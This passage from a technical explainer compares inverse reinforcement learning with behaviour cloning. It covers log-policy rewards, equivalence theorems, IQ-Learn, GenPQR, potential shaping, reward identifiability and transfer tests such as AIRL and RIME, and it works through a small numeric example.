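Here |S| is the number of states, and the difference is the largest gap between the probabilities that the expert and the learner give to any set of state-action pairs. The learner's average reward per step is then also within η of the expert's, for any true reward between 0 and 1. Both policies must be able to reach every state from every other without getting locked into a fixed cycle. The bound is loose. With 100 states, a mixing time of 5, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires a billion recorded steps.

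In practice, far less expert data was enough. Ciosek tested the method on four simulated robots, replacing the all-or-nothing reward with one that falls as the learner moves away from the nearest recorded pair. The proof does not cover this version. With 16 full episodes of expert data, every method except cloning worked well, including GAIL. On the Hopper task, training took 99 minutes with the fixed reward, 214 minutes with GAIL, and 17 seconds with cloning, which produced the worst policy.

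This reward describes what the expert wants even less well than GAIL's does, because an excellent action earns nothing if the expert never took it. It shows that reinforcement learning can be useful for imitation without any attempt to infer the expert's preferences.

The method fails when the expert is random, as in the small problem. The recordings eventually include y, so y earns 1 like everything else, and a learner that always picks y looks perfect even though its true return is zero. Ciosek notes that no other fixed reward would solve this with a single run of ordinary reinforcement learning, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. A soft learner can reproduce a random expert if the fixed reward is the logarithm of the expert's policy, but writing down that reward requires already knowing the policy.

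## The argument from likelihood: two steps amount to fitting the policy to the data

Behaviour cloning estimates the expert's policy, and the logarithm of that estimate can be used as a reward. Soft optimisation of this reward gives back the cloned policy. This supports a stronger reduction than the one from duality, because visit matching still requires practice in an environment or a model of one, whereas cloning requires only the recordings.

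### The logarithm of a policy as a reward

Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and define

r(s, a) = β log π(a|s)

To find the soft-optimal policy for this reward, work backwards from the end of the episode:

1. At the last decision nothing follows, so the soft action value Q(s, a) is just β log π(a|s).
2. The soft value of the state is β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β), which equals β log Σ π(a|s). The probabilities add up to one, so the value is zero.
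3. One decision earlier, every possible next state is therefore worth zero. The soft action value is again β log π(a|s), and the state is again worth zero. The same holds all the way back to the start.
4. The soft-optimal policy is exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), which is π(a|s).

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call these rewards myopic because a soft learner needs to consider only the immediate reward. The transition probabilities make no difference, since every possible next state has a value of zero.

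In the small problem, cloning with unlimited data gives the expert's own policy. With β = 1, the calculation goes as follows.

| Action | Cloned probability | Reward, log π | Soft value of what follows | Probability after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| short | 0.422 | −0.862 | 0 | 0.422 |
| long | 0.578 | −0.549 | 0 | 0.578 |
| x | 0.731 | −0.313 | 0 | 0.731 |
| y | 0.269 | −1.313 | 0 | 0.269 |

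Under the true reward, "long" has an immediate reward of 0 and is attractive only because of the choice that follows, which has a value of 1.313. Under the log-policy reward, that choice has a value of log(0.731 + 0.269) = 0, and the immediate reward for "long" already reflects the preference for it.

The construction works equally well for a foolish policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy giving every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward, which need not be the expert's actual reward. We therefore learn nothing about the expert's aims by finding a reward that fits the behaviour, unless we have ruled out most rewards beforehand.

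### The equivalence theorem

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this observation into a general theorem. It compares maximum likelihood with min-max IRL, the method described earlier that drops the luck term. They count two fitting problems as equivalent if their candidates pair off one to one and both problems rank the pairs in the same order, so that solving one solves the other. Their Theorem 3.1 has two parts:

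- **Starting from rewards.** Choose a reward class, and collect the soft-optimal policies of all its members into a policy class. With unlimited data, min-max IRL over the rewards is equivalent to maximum likelihood over those policies. With limited data, this still holds if the starting state and all transitions are certain.
- **Starting from policies.** Choose a policy class, and collect β log π for all its members into a reward class. Min-max IRL over those rewards is equivalent to maximum likelihood over the policies, with limited or unlimited data and with any transitions.

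When starting from rewards, those that differ only by potential shaping must count as a single candidate, since they lead to the same policy. When starting from policies, their logarithms must be bounded, which excludes an expert who never takes some action. The theorem also requires a temperature above zero, so it doesn't cover maximum margin planning or other methods that assume exact optimality.

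The proof compares the two losses on a single demonstration τ. Write J\*(r) for the best soft value that any policy can achieve under the reward r, averaged over starting states. The min-max loss is J\*(r) minus the total reward r(τ) along the demonstration. For a soft-optimal policy, β log π(a|s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s) at every step. Adding these up over the demonstration gives the return decomposition:

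[J\*(r) − r(τ)] + luck = −β Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The right-hand side is β times the loss that maximum likelihood minimises. "Luck" is the term from the earlier discussion of random transitions, plus any luck in the starting state.

The small problem has deterministic transitions. Under the true reward, J\* is 1.862 and the demonstration "long, then y" has a return of 0, so its min-max loss is 1.862. The expert produces that trajectory with probability 0.155, and −log 0.155 is also 1.862. Under the log-policy reward, J\* is 0 and the return is −0.549 − 1.313 = −1.862, so the loss is the same.

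Both parts of the theorem follow from the conditions under which luck is zero. With unlimited data, it averages to zero for any reward. When transitions are deterministic, it is zero in every demonstration. Under a log-policy reward, it is zero even when transitions are random, because all states have the same value, so no outcome is luckier than another.

### What random transitions do to the fit

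The min-max loss stays convex in the reward even if transitions are random, because J\*(r) is the maximum of a set of linear functions, one for each policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a small example in which the likelihood loss is no longer convex.

A learner first chooses between a sure action, which leads to state B, and a gamble, which leads to A or B with equal probability. Neither choice pays anything. In each state, it can then collect a reward, θ_A in state A or θ_B in state B, or take another action that pays nothing. The data consist of one demonstration, in which the expert took the gamble, landed in B and collected. They calculate the likelihood loss for two candidate rewards and for the reward halfway between them. The return decomposition splits each result into its two parts:

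| θ_A and θ_B | Min-max loss | Luck | Likelihood loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 4 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| −1 and 3 (halfway) | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| −4 and 2 | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

A convex loss can't be higher halfway between two points than it is at both of them. The min-max loss meets this condition, but the likelihood loss doesn't because of the luck term. A high θ_B explains why the expert collected in B, but it also makes the sure route to B more attractive, so the gamble becomes harder to explain. A search that only moves downhill may therefore stop at a poor reward.

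The likelihood loss remains convex if only the starting state is random. In that case, it is the same as the min-max loss for an environment that starts in each state as often as the recordings do.

Cloning avoids the difficulty when the policy class is simple enough. One example is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state, where the best fit is the observed frequency of each action in each state. Cloning doesn't use the soft Bellman equations, so the randomness of the transitions doesn't enter the calculation.

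### IQ-Learn

Several methods use the close link between rewards and policies to avoid training a new policy for every candidate reward. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *IQ-Learn* (2021), replaced the reward and the policy with a single table or network of soft action values Q. With the temperature set to 1, Q determines both:

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over actions a

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

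r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′), summed over next states s′

For a given policy, rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one. The game between a policy and a reward therefore becomes a search for a single function, Q, and Garg and colleagues prove that the objective of this search is concave in Q. They also penalise large rewards, most often by subtracting a quarter of the squared reward, averaged over the expert's visits.

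When the learner has only the demonstrations, the objective simplifies to

minimise the average of −[Q(s, a) − V(s)] + ¼ [r(s, a)]² over the expert's state-action pairs

Since Q(s, a) − V(s) is log π(a|s), the first term is the loss that behaviour cloning minimises. Garg and colleagues note that the method resembles an earlier form of cloning with a penalty. The environment's transitions affect only the squared term, so without it the method would be behaviour cloning.

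The squared term also determines which reward the method recovers. Adding the same number to the value of every action in a state changes the reward but not the policy, and *IRL Identification Boundaries*, a page in the documentation of the software library econirl, shows that such shifts don't affect the part of the objective that fits the policy. In the small problem, with the policy fixed at the expert's, the rewards that minimize the total squared reward over the expert's visits are 0.109 for "short", −0.080 for "long", 0.189 for x and −0.811 for y. The true rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The method gets the difference between x and y right, but it gives y a large negative reward only because the squared term penalizes rewards less when they are close to zero.

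Garg and colleagues tested the method with and without practice. On three simple control tasks, where the learner could use only the recordings, the method did much better than cloning and several others. It needed only one demonstration to match the expert on Acrobot, a task in which the learner swings up a two-part pendulum. On five simulated robots, the learner again started from one demonstration but could also practise. The method scored 5,227 on Humanoid, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL, and 4,363 on Ant, compared with 4,700 for the expert and 2,299 for GAIL. The robot comparison left out cloning, so it shows an advantage over adversarial methods but doesn't test whether the method beats fitting the policy directly.

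The learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Because of how the penalty selects the reward, we can't tell from this one task how close the agreement would be on others. Garg and colleagues warn that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's transitions, so they are hard to reuse in other environments.

### Cloning first, then practising

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, use the log-policy reward itself. Ho and Ermon had suggested starting GAIL from a cloned policy to save practice, but Watson and colleagues point out that optimising against a reward that is still inaccurate undoes much of the benefit. If the reward comes from the clone, the clone is already optimal for it when practice begins. Their method has four steps:

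1. Clone the expert.
2. Fix the reward at α [log π(a|s) − log p(a|s)], where π is the clone, α is a temperature and p is a reference policy that chooses all actions equally often.
3. Set the initial action values to agree with this reward.
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, in the environment or on recorded data, without changing the reward again.

Subtracting log p gives an action zero reward when the clone is neutral towards it. In the second state of the small problem, with α = 1, x earns 0.380 and y earns −0.620. In a state unlike any in the recordings, the clone should have no preference, so every action should earn zero. Ordinary neural networks can make confident predictions for inputs unlike their training data, so Watson and colleagues designed the network to return to the reference policy away from the data.

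As argued at the start of this section, exact soft optimisation with the same temperature and reference policy would not change the clone. The fourth step can improve on the clone because Watson and colleagues allow a different temperature during practice and allow the learner to be kept close to the clone instead of to the reference policy.

Suppose a learner has strayed into an unfamiliar state and can either return to the second state of the small problem or stay among unfamiliar ones. At the original temperature, both options have a value of zero, so the learner has no reason to return. At half that temperature, still measured against the reference policy, the second state has a value of 0.097 and the unfamiliar ones remain at zero, so the learner gains by returning to where the demonstrations show what to do. Cloning alone can't teach this, because the demonstrations contain no examples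 of an expert who has strayed.

Watson and colleagues reported that their method trained stably with little tuning and achieved strong results on simulated robots, including on tasks where the learner receives only images. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) reported that the original software struggled with harder image-based tasks, partly because the network's parameters grew out of control during training. They fixed this and applied the method to pi-0.5, a large pretrained policy for robot arms.

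Retraining pi-0.5, which has billions of parameters, by trial and error would take too much computation, so Scherer and colleagues froze it and trained a small policy alongside it. They first trained the small policy to imitate the demonstrations and derived the reward from that clone. The robot then carried out the average of the two policies' actions. Letting the small policy learn only a correction to pi-0.5 worked worse. They attribute this to the reward, which in this setup reflected pi-0.5's errors instead of what the demonstrators did.

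The experiments used six simulated manipulation tasks with 200 demonstrations each. Every method trained for about half a million steps with five random seeds. The method matched or improved on pi-0.5 on all six tasks and succeeded at least 90% of the time on five. It also did better than reinforcement learning methods that received only a sparse task reward. One of these had the same cloned starting policy, the same kind of network and the same demonstrations, so the reward is the most likely reason for the difference. On a real robot, pi-0.5 learned to succeed at one task with less than 30 minutes of practice.

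These results show that a second step can be worth taking after cloning, even if its reward contains no more information than the clone. Much of what the second step added came from practice. The simulator also ended an episode when the task succeeded, which gave the learners some information about the goal that wasn't in the demonstrations.

### Classification and a few regressions

An economist who wants the reward itself can also begin by cloning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* describes a method called GenPQR, short for Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward. It begins from the fact that log π already explains the behaviour perfectly, and then looks for the version of that reward that satisfies an extra condition chosen by the observer:

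Σ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s), summed over actions a, in every state s

Here μ is a reference policy and g is a known function. If μ always picks one particular action, the condition fixes that action's reward, as Kang and colleagues do. If μ picks all actions equally often and g is zero, the rewards in each state must average zero. The method then has three steps:

1. Estimate π by classification, that is, by predicting the expert's action from the state. This is behaviour cloning.
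2. Solve Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[Σ μ(b|s′) Q(s′, b)], where the expectation is over the next state s′ and the sum is over its actions b.
3. Set r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(b|s) Q(s, b) + g(s), where the sum is over the actions b in state s.

The equation in the second step only evaluates the fixed policy μ and contains no maximum, soft or otherwise. Standard regression methods can solve it from recorded transitions. The observer solves it once, whereas the fitting loop has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward.

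In the small problem, suppose the observer knows that "long" and y give zero reward. Then g is 0, and μ chooses "long" and y.

| Action | log π | Q | Recovered reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | −0.313 | −0.313 | 1 |
| y | −1.313 | −1.313 | 0 |
| short | −0.862 | −0.862 | 1 |
| long | −0.549 | −0.549 − 1.313 = −1.862 | 0 |

These are the true rewards. If the observer had assumed instead that rewards average zero in each state, the same clone would have given 0.25 for "short", −0.25 for "long", 0.5 for x and −0.5 for y. The observer can't determine from the data which condition is right, since both sets of rewards predict the same behaviour.

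Many uses of a reward don't require this choice. Theorem 2 of the paper states that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under log π as under the recovered reward, if the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. For example, the expert and a policy that makes each decision by tossing a coin have expected returns of 0.845 and 0.750 under the true reward, and −1.017 and −1.112 under the log-policy reward, a gap of 0.095 in both cases. This result is valuable to critics of the two-step route because it extends their case from imitating the expert to judging other policies by the expert's standards. The paper lists the exceptions as changed transitions, a changed discount factor and questions about the reward's own structure.

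The logarithm is the weak point because it magnifies errors in the estimated probabilities of rare actions. About 18% of sets of ten demonstrations from this expert contain no y, and a clone that copied the observed frequencies would then give y a reward of minus infinity. In practice the classifier has to keep all probabilities above zero, and how it does so affects the estimated reward.

The paper's experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that also starts from an estimated policy but needs one action that has a known reward and that the expert takes often. GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately, and it was more stable when the expert rarely took the action with the known reward or when there were many actions. In a test with 20 actions, using a separate sample of recorded outcomes to set the condition on the rewards improved GenPQR further.

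### Two readings of "always"

If the claim that one can always condense the two steps into one means only that together they turn demonstrations into a policy, it is trivially true. Any procedure that learns a policy from demonstrations does that, whatever it computes on the way. But the claim then gives no reason to leave out the reward, because it doesn't provide another way to find the policy.

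The more interesting claim is that a direct fit can find the same policy without rewards or planning. This is correct if one starts with a policy class, such as all the policies that a certain neural network can represent. The matching rewards are then the logarithms of those policies, and min-max IRL over these rewards is an indirect way to clone the expert.

Someone who begins with a reward class is in a different position. In the small problem, let "short" and x pay θ while "long" and y pay nothing. Write p for the probability of "short" and q for the probability of x. The soft Bellman equations give

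q = e^θ / (e^θ + 1) and p = e^θ / (2e^θ + 1)

and eliminating θ gives p = q/(1 + q). The permitted policies form a single curve, and one can fit a point on it without mentioning a reward. For the ten demonstrations from the previous section (five "short", three "long, then x", two "long, then y"), the log-likelihood along the curve is

8 log q + 2 log(1 − q) − 10 log(1 + q)

The likelihood is highest at q = 2/3, which makes p = 0.4, the same policy that the two steps gave. Cloning with every policy allowed gives the observed frequencies, p = 0.5 and q = 0.6. The two answers differ because of the policy class, not the number of steps.

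The direct fit along the curve doesn't use θ, but the formula for the curve came from solving the planning problem for every θ. With two decisions, this takes a line of algebra. For a road network as large as the one in the Pittsburgh taxi study, nobody has a formula for the policies that the rewards allow, so finding the policy for a given set of weights requires solving the soft Bellman equations for each destination. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore classify maximum likelihood over a class of such policies as a form of IRL.

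Cloning first and working out the reward afterwards only partly avoids this. If we apply GenPQR to the clone with p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, again assuming that "long" and y have zero reward, we get a reward of 0.916 for "short" and 0.405 for x, but the reward class requires the two to be equal. Maximum likelihood gives 0.693 for both, but to weigh the evidence from the two decisions correctly we have to account for how θ affects both, which again means planning.

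The argument that IRL reduces to cloning is therefore strongest when the designer has no particular restriction on rewards in mind, or when a policy class expresses the same restriction directly. Leaving computation aside, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour similarly prefer IRL when a reward with few parameters can explain the expert but the policy is hard to describe directly, and cloning when a simple policy class contains the expert's policy but no reward in the available class would produce it.

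A policy class derived from rewards is also specific to one environment. Suppose "long" led to the second state only half the time and otherwise ended the episode with nothing. With the same rewards, the permitted policies would satisfy p/(1 − p) = q/√(1 − q). At θ = 1, the expert would choose "short" with probability 0.585 instead of 0.422. A learner restricted to the old curve could not represent this policy, and finding the new curve would require planning again from the rewards.

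## Whether the inferred reward holds when the environment changes

In the changed problem, where "long" reaches the second state only half the time, a clone of the expert's old behaviour still goes short with probability 0.422, when it should now do so with probability 0.585. Robert Lucas described this kind of failure in economics in 1976, arguing that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a model built from their past rules will mispredict their response to a new policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give this as a reason to look for the specific rewards people face rather than any rewards that fit their behaviour.

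Replanning for the new conditions with the expert's reward gives 0.585, but the observer knows only a reward that fits the demonstrations. The log-policy reward fits them perfectly, and replanning with it gives 0.422 again.

### Potential shaping

Take any function Φ of the state, known as a potential, and define a new reward

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s), summed over next states s′

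This is potential shaping. Over an episode, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel on average, as the soft values did in the formula for whole trajectories. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best, with or without a bonus for randomness.

The log-policy reward is the true reward after shaping. For a soft-optimal expert, β log π(a|s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), and replacing Q by its soft Bellman equation gives

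β log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) − V(s)

The potential here is the expert's soft value, which is 1.862 at the start, 1.313 in the second state and 0 at the end.

| Action | True reward | Plus value of next state | Minus value of current state | Log-policy reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| short | 1 | 0 | 1.862 | −0.862 |
| long | 0 | 1.313 | 1.862 | −0.549 |
| x | 1 | 0 | 1.313 | −0.313 |
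| y | 0 | 0 | 1.313 | −1.313 |

The cancellation also explains the policy-comparison theorem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, because all the rewards that fit the expert's policy differ only by shaping.

### Where the log-policy reward fails

In the table, "long" gets a credit of 1.313 for leading to the second state. Under the new transitions the credit should be half that, but the learner still collects all of it whenever it chooses "long", even if the episode then ends immediately. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) argue more generally in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a shaped reward for states and actions has the old transitions built into it, so it may lead to different behaviour under new ones.

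A greedy learner does even worse. Going short returns 1 under the true reward, while going long and picking x returns 0.5 on average. The two plans are worth −0.862 and −0.549 − ½ · 0.313 = −0.705 under the log-policy reward, so the learner always goes long and gets a true return of 0.5. The clone would get 0.633 despite its mistakes. Planning with a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can therefore be worse than copying that behaviour.

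The difficulty would disappear if the reward could also depend on the next state. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping by the potential of the state actually reached preserves the optimal policy whatever the transitions are. With such a reward, "long" would earn −0.549 when it reaches the second state and −1.862 when it ends the episode, and a soft learner would correctly choose "short" with probability 0.585. But "long" never ended the episode in the original environment, so the observer has no recordings from which to infer the −1.862 reward.

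### Closed roads

The inferred reward still holds after some changes to the environment. Suppose that x is no longer available, so anyone who reaches the second state has to take y. The remaining actions, including "long", lead to the same states as before, so the shaping terms still cancel.

| Change | "Short" under the true reward | Under the log-policy reward | Clone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
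| None | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.422 |
| x unavailable | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.422 |
| "Long" works half the time | 0.585 | 0.422 | 0.422 |

The policy-comparison theorem covers the removal of an action, because this only narrows the choice to policies that never use that action. A planner who has to send drivers around a closed road could therefore use the logarithm of a cloned policy as the reward, as long as the closure doesn't change conditions on the other roads. Following the cloned policy directly would still lead drivers to the closed road. The planner would also need accurate action probabilities along the detour, which few of the recorded drivers may have taken.

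If a robot can still push against a newly built wall, it can keep collecting the reward for moving in that direction, which it couldn't do if the wall removed that action from its options.

### How much one environment leaves open

Cao and colleagues describe every reward that could have produced a given soft-optimal policy. Their Theorem 1 says that for any function v of the state there is exactly one such reward whose soft value is v:

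r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The reason is that with n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n unknowns, one soft value for each state. The theorem covers infinite-horizon discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extended results of this kind to continuous ones.

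The small problem has two unknowns, the soft values of the start and of the second state. Only the second affects the prediction for the changed problem. Several ways of choosing a reward have come up in earlier sections, and they imply different values for it:

| Choice of reward | Soft value of second state | Predicted "short" after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-policy reward | 0 | 0.422 |
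| Smallest squared reward, as in IQ-Learn | 0.502 | 0.484 |
| Rewards average zero in each state | 0.813 | 0.523 |
| "Long" and y pay nothing (true) | 1.313 | 0.585 |
| One unit moved from "long" to x and y | 2.313 | 0.699 |

All five rewards reproduce the original behaviour exactly. If the value of the second state can be any number, the prediction can be anything between 0 and 1, so even unlimited data from the original environment wouldn't narrow it down. The correct answer in the fourth row comes from knowing the rewards for two of the actions beforehand.

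Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues consider several sources of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories, and work out which changes to the reward would leave the data from each source the same. For each use of the reward, such as finding an optimal policy, they also work out which changes would leave the result the same. The ambiguity is harmless if none of the changes that the data cannot rule out would affect the result. By this test, demonstrations from one environment are enough for choosing a policy there, but generally not for choosing one under new transitions.

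### Watching the expert in a second environment

One remedy is to observe the same expert, or another with the same reward, under different conditions. In the original small problem, the logarithm of the odds of "short" against "long" was −0.313. In the changed problem it is log(0.585/0.415), or 0.343. The rewards of "short" and "long" are the same in both, so the rise of 0.657 must come from losing half the value of the second state. That value is therefore 1.313, which makes x worth 1, y worth 0, and "short" worth 1 more than "long". The observer still can't tell whether the expert gets a fixed bonus at the first decision whatever it chooses, but such a bonus wouldn't change behaviour in this problem.

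Changing the discount factor can have the same effect. An expert who gave the second decision half as much weight would also go short with probability 0.585, and the observer could make the same calculation.

Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues shows that, in general, two observed policies determine the reward up to a constant if their environments are "value-distinguishing". Environments are value-distinguishing if a change in the reward can amount to shaping in both only when the potential is constant in at least one. The condition involves one equation for each state and action but only two unknowns for each state, so it holds if the actions affect the transitions in sufficiently varied ways. If the two experts don't share a reward, there may be no reward that fits both.

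Cao and colleagues also show that a single environment can be enough if the expert faces a deadline and the reward stays the same over time. With one decision left, the expert weighs only the immediate reward and a known final payoff. When more decisions remain, it also weighs the future, so comparing its choices in the same state at these two times separates the immediate reward from the rest. This requires that the possible sequences of actions differ enough in the states they visit and that the expert can reach every state. This comparison isn't possible in the small problem because each decision comes up at only one time.

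These results assume that the observer knows the expert's policies exactly. With a finite set of recordings, two environments can be different enough in theory but still too similar to be useful. Suppose the second environment differs from the first only in that "long" works 95% of the time. The observer must divide the shift in the log-odds by 0.05 to get the value of the second state, which multiplies any sampling error by 20. With 1,000 recordings from each environment, the standard error is about 1.8, larger than the value itself. If "long" instead works half the time in the second environment, the standard error is about 0.18.

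Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this difficulty is general. Paul Rolland and colleagues had earlier guaranteed transfer from two experts whose transitions satisfy a matrix rank condition, but that condition is no longer sufficient when the observer has only demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead require the two sets of transitions to differ sufficiently, which ensures that the recovered reward transfers to any transitions. They also give a condition under which one expert is enough for small changes. In the small problem, if "long" fails 1% of the time, the probability of "short" is 0.426 under the true reward and 0.422 under the log-policy reward, an error that would hardly matter.

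### Restricting the reward to states

When there is only one environment to learn from, one can limit the rewards under consideration. Fu and colleagues did this in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which resembles GAIL but gives its discriminator a particular form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π is the learner's policy, and D estimates the probability that an action came from the expert. Once the learner matches the expert, D is ½ everywhere, so exp(f) equals the expert's action probability. If f can be any function of state and action, AIRL therefore ends up with the log-policy reward. Fu and colleagues call it heavily entangled with the environment it came from, and split f into two parts to avoid it:

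f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reward to keep, and h is meant to absorb the shaping. Because g depends only on the state, it cannot include credit for choosing an action that leads to a good state. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state and transitions are deterministic, g recovers it up to a constant and h recovers the soft value. The proof also requires that chains of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either in one step. Otherwise, different parts of the environment could each have their own constant.

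The econirl documentation explains why random transitions break the result. The expert's preference for an action reflects an average over possible next states, but h(s′) is evaluated at the one that occurred.

Many tasks fit the restriction, such as reaching a place or keeping a robot moving forwards, but a driver's dislike of left turns doesn't unless the state records the last turn. In the small problem, a reward that depended only on the current state would be the same for x and y, so a soft learner would choose between them with equal probability. One could instead attach rewards to the final states that "short", x and y lead to. But when "long" fails in the changed problem, the episode ends in a final state that no demonstration contains, and the observer would have to guess its reward.

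### Transfer tests with adversarial IRL

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. AIRL recovered this reward when the learned reward could depend only on the state, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new transitions. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, the trained policy was only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

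Two harder tests used simulated control tasks. In one, a point had to go left around a wall to reach a goal in the training maze, but right in the test maze. Only AIRL with state-only rewards produced policies that consistently reached the goal. With action-dependent rewards, the learner kept trying the old, now blocked path. In the other test, a four-legged robot learned to run, then had to move with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. When trained on the state-only reward, it turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. It scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for a GAIL policy carried over unchanged and 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward.

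The robot result shows that a learned reward can be useful in a body that the expert never had, although training on it led to less than half the score that training on the true reward did. The comparison with GAIL is weaker evidence against direct imitation, because the GAIL policy was not trained on the damaged robot, whereas AIRL trained a new policy there. The comparison also included AIRL with action-dependent rewards, which failed to get the damaged robot moving forwards, and an adversarial form of guided cost learning, which performed poorly even on the original task.

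The state-only restriction may also reduce performance when the environment stays the same. With 50 demonstrations on the ordinary HalfCheetah task, AIRL scored 1,840 with action-dependent rewards and 892 with state-only ones, while GAIL scored 1,643. The restriction made less difference on the other three tasks. A designer who doesn't expect the environment to change has little reason to use the restriction.

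There is less evidence from outside simulation. Tran and colleagues found that studies of travel behaviour still offer limited evidence of transfer from one network to another, and the Google Maps rewards lost some accuracy when transferred between cities.

### Averaging over the rewards that fit

Without a second environment or a reason to restrict the reward, one still needs a way to choose a policy using the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, distinguish three approaches. Many algorithms use an arbitrary fitting reward, with no guarantee that it transfers. Cautious algorithms choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the fitting rewards, which can be hard to compute and may lead to timid behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average the fitting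 rewards and plan with that average, known as the centroid.

The average depends on how one weights the candidates. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 seems neutral, but it makes some expert policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any data. Lazzati and Metelli instead give equal weight to all rewards whose optimal values, and whose differences in value between actions, stay within fixed bounds. Under this weighting no policy has a head start in the original environment, and the average has a simple formula for each behaviour assumption:

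- For an expert who never errs, it is 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visits, and 0 for the other actions there. Ciosek's fixed reward has the same form.
- For an expert who follows ordinary values, it is log π(a|s) minus the logarithm of the highest action probability in that state.
- For a soft-optimal expert, it is log π(a|s).

The last result follows from Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues. The rewards that fit the demonstrations differ only in v, and since v and −v have equal weight, the terms in v average out. Someone who has only the demonstrations and takes this apparently impartial average gets the logarithm of a cloned policy. This supports the critics' view that such an observer has learned nothing beyond the policy, though the logarithm can still be useful for planning, as the closed-road example showed.

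Lazzati and Metelli then plan greedily, without a bonus for randomness. In the changed small problem, greedy planning led to going long every time, for a return of 0.5. They prove that, in the original environment, the greedy policy for the centroid is also optimal for the expert's true reward if the behaviour assumption is correct.

Lazzati and Metelli's simulations used a ten-by-ten grid in which a learner can move in four directions or stay put. The new environment reversed the moves, so that "left" moved the learner right, and some versions also put certain cells off limits. They compared the centroid's policy with one that matched the expert's visits in the old grid as closely as the new grid allowed. The two policies were similar. Both favoured the expert's actions in the states where the expert had taken them, but the centroid gave every visited state equal weight, while the visit-matching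 policy gave more weight to states the expert had visited more often. Lazzati and Metelli present the simulations as illustrations and report no returns, so the simulations don't show that the centroid beats direct imitation. If anything, the similarity suggests that the averaged reward encodes the expert's actions more than the expert's destination.

### Imitating experts in several environments

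A direct imitator can also use demonstrations from more than one environment. In *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, Chae, Han and colleagues (2022) trained one policy to cope with a range of gravities or body weights without inferring a reward. The learner practised on simulated robots at, for example, both 50% and 150% of normal gravity, with 50 recorded episodes from a separate expert for each setting.

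In a single environment, the visits determine the policy, at least in the states it reaches. Chae and colleagues point out that this guarantee fails for visits averaged over several environments, so matching the experts' average visits would not be enough. Their method, RIME, compares action choices instead. It trains a discriminator for every pairing of a practice environment with an expert. At each step, the learner's training signal comes from the expert its action resembles least, so the learner cannot do well by copying one expert and ignoring the others.

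They tested the policies at 21 levels of gravity from 50% to 150%. Each entry below gives the average return over these levels, followed by the lowest return.

| Robot | Cloning | GAIL on pooled data | RIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 1,130 / 649 | 1,798 / 959 | 2,887 / 2,332 |
| Walker | 971 / 313 | 3,287 / 1,257 | 4,577 / 4,261 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,299 / −18 | 3,689 / 2,998 | 4,269 / 3,712 |
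| Ant | 2,334 / 1,989 | 3,614 / 2,857 | 4,402 / 3,910 |

On Hopper, GAIL trained at a single gravity level did well only very close to that level. RIME, trained at two levels, did well across the whole interval between them. It also did well when gravity and mass varied together, even though it had experts only at the four extreme combinations. Adding a third training level improved many of the results, but not all.

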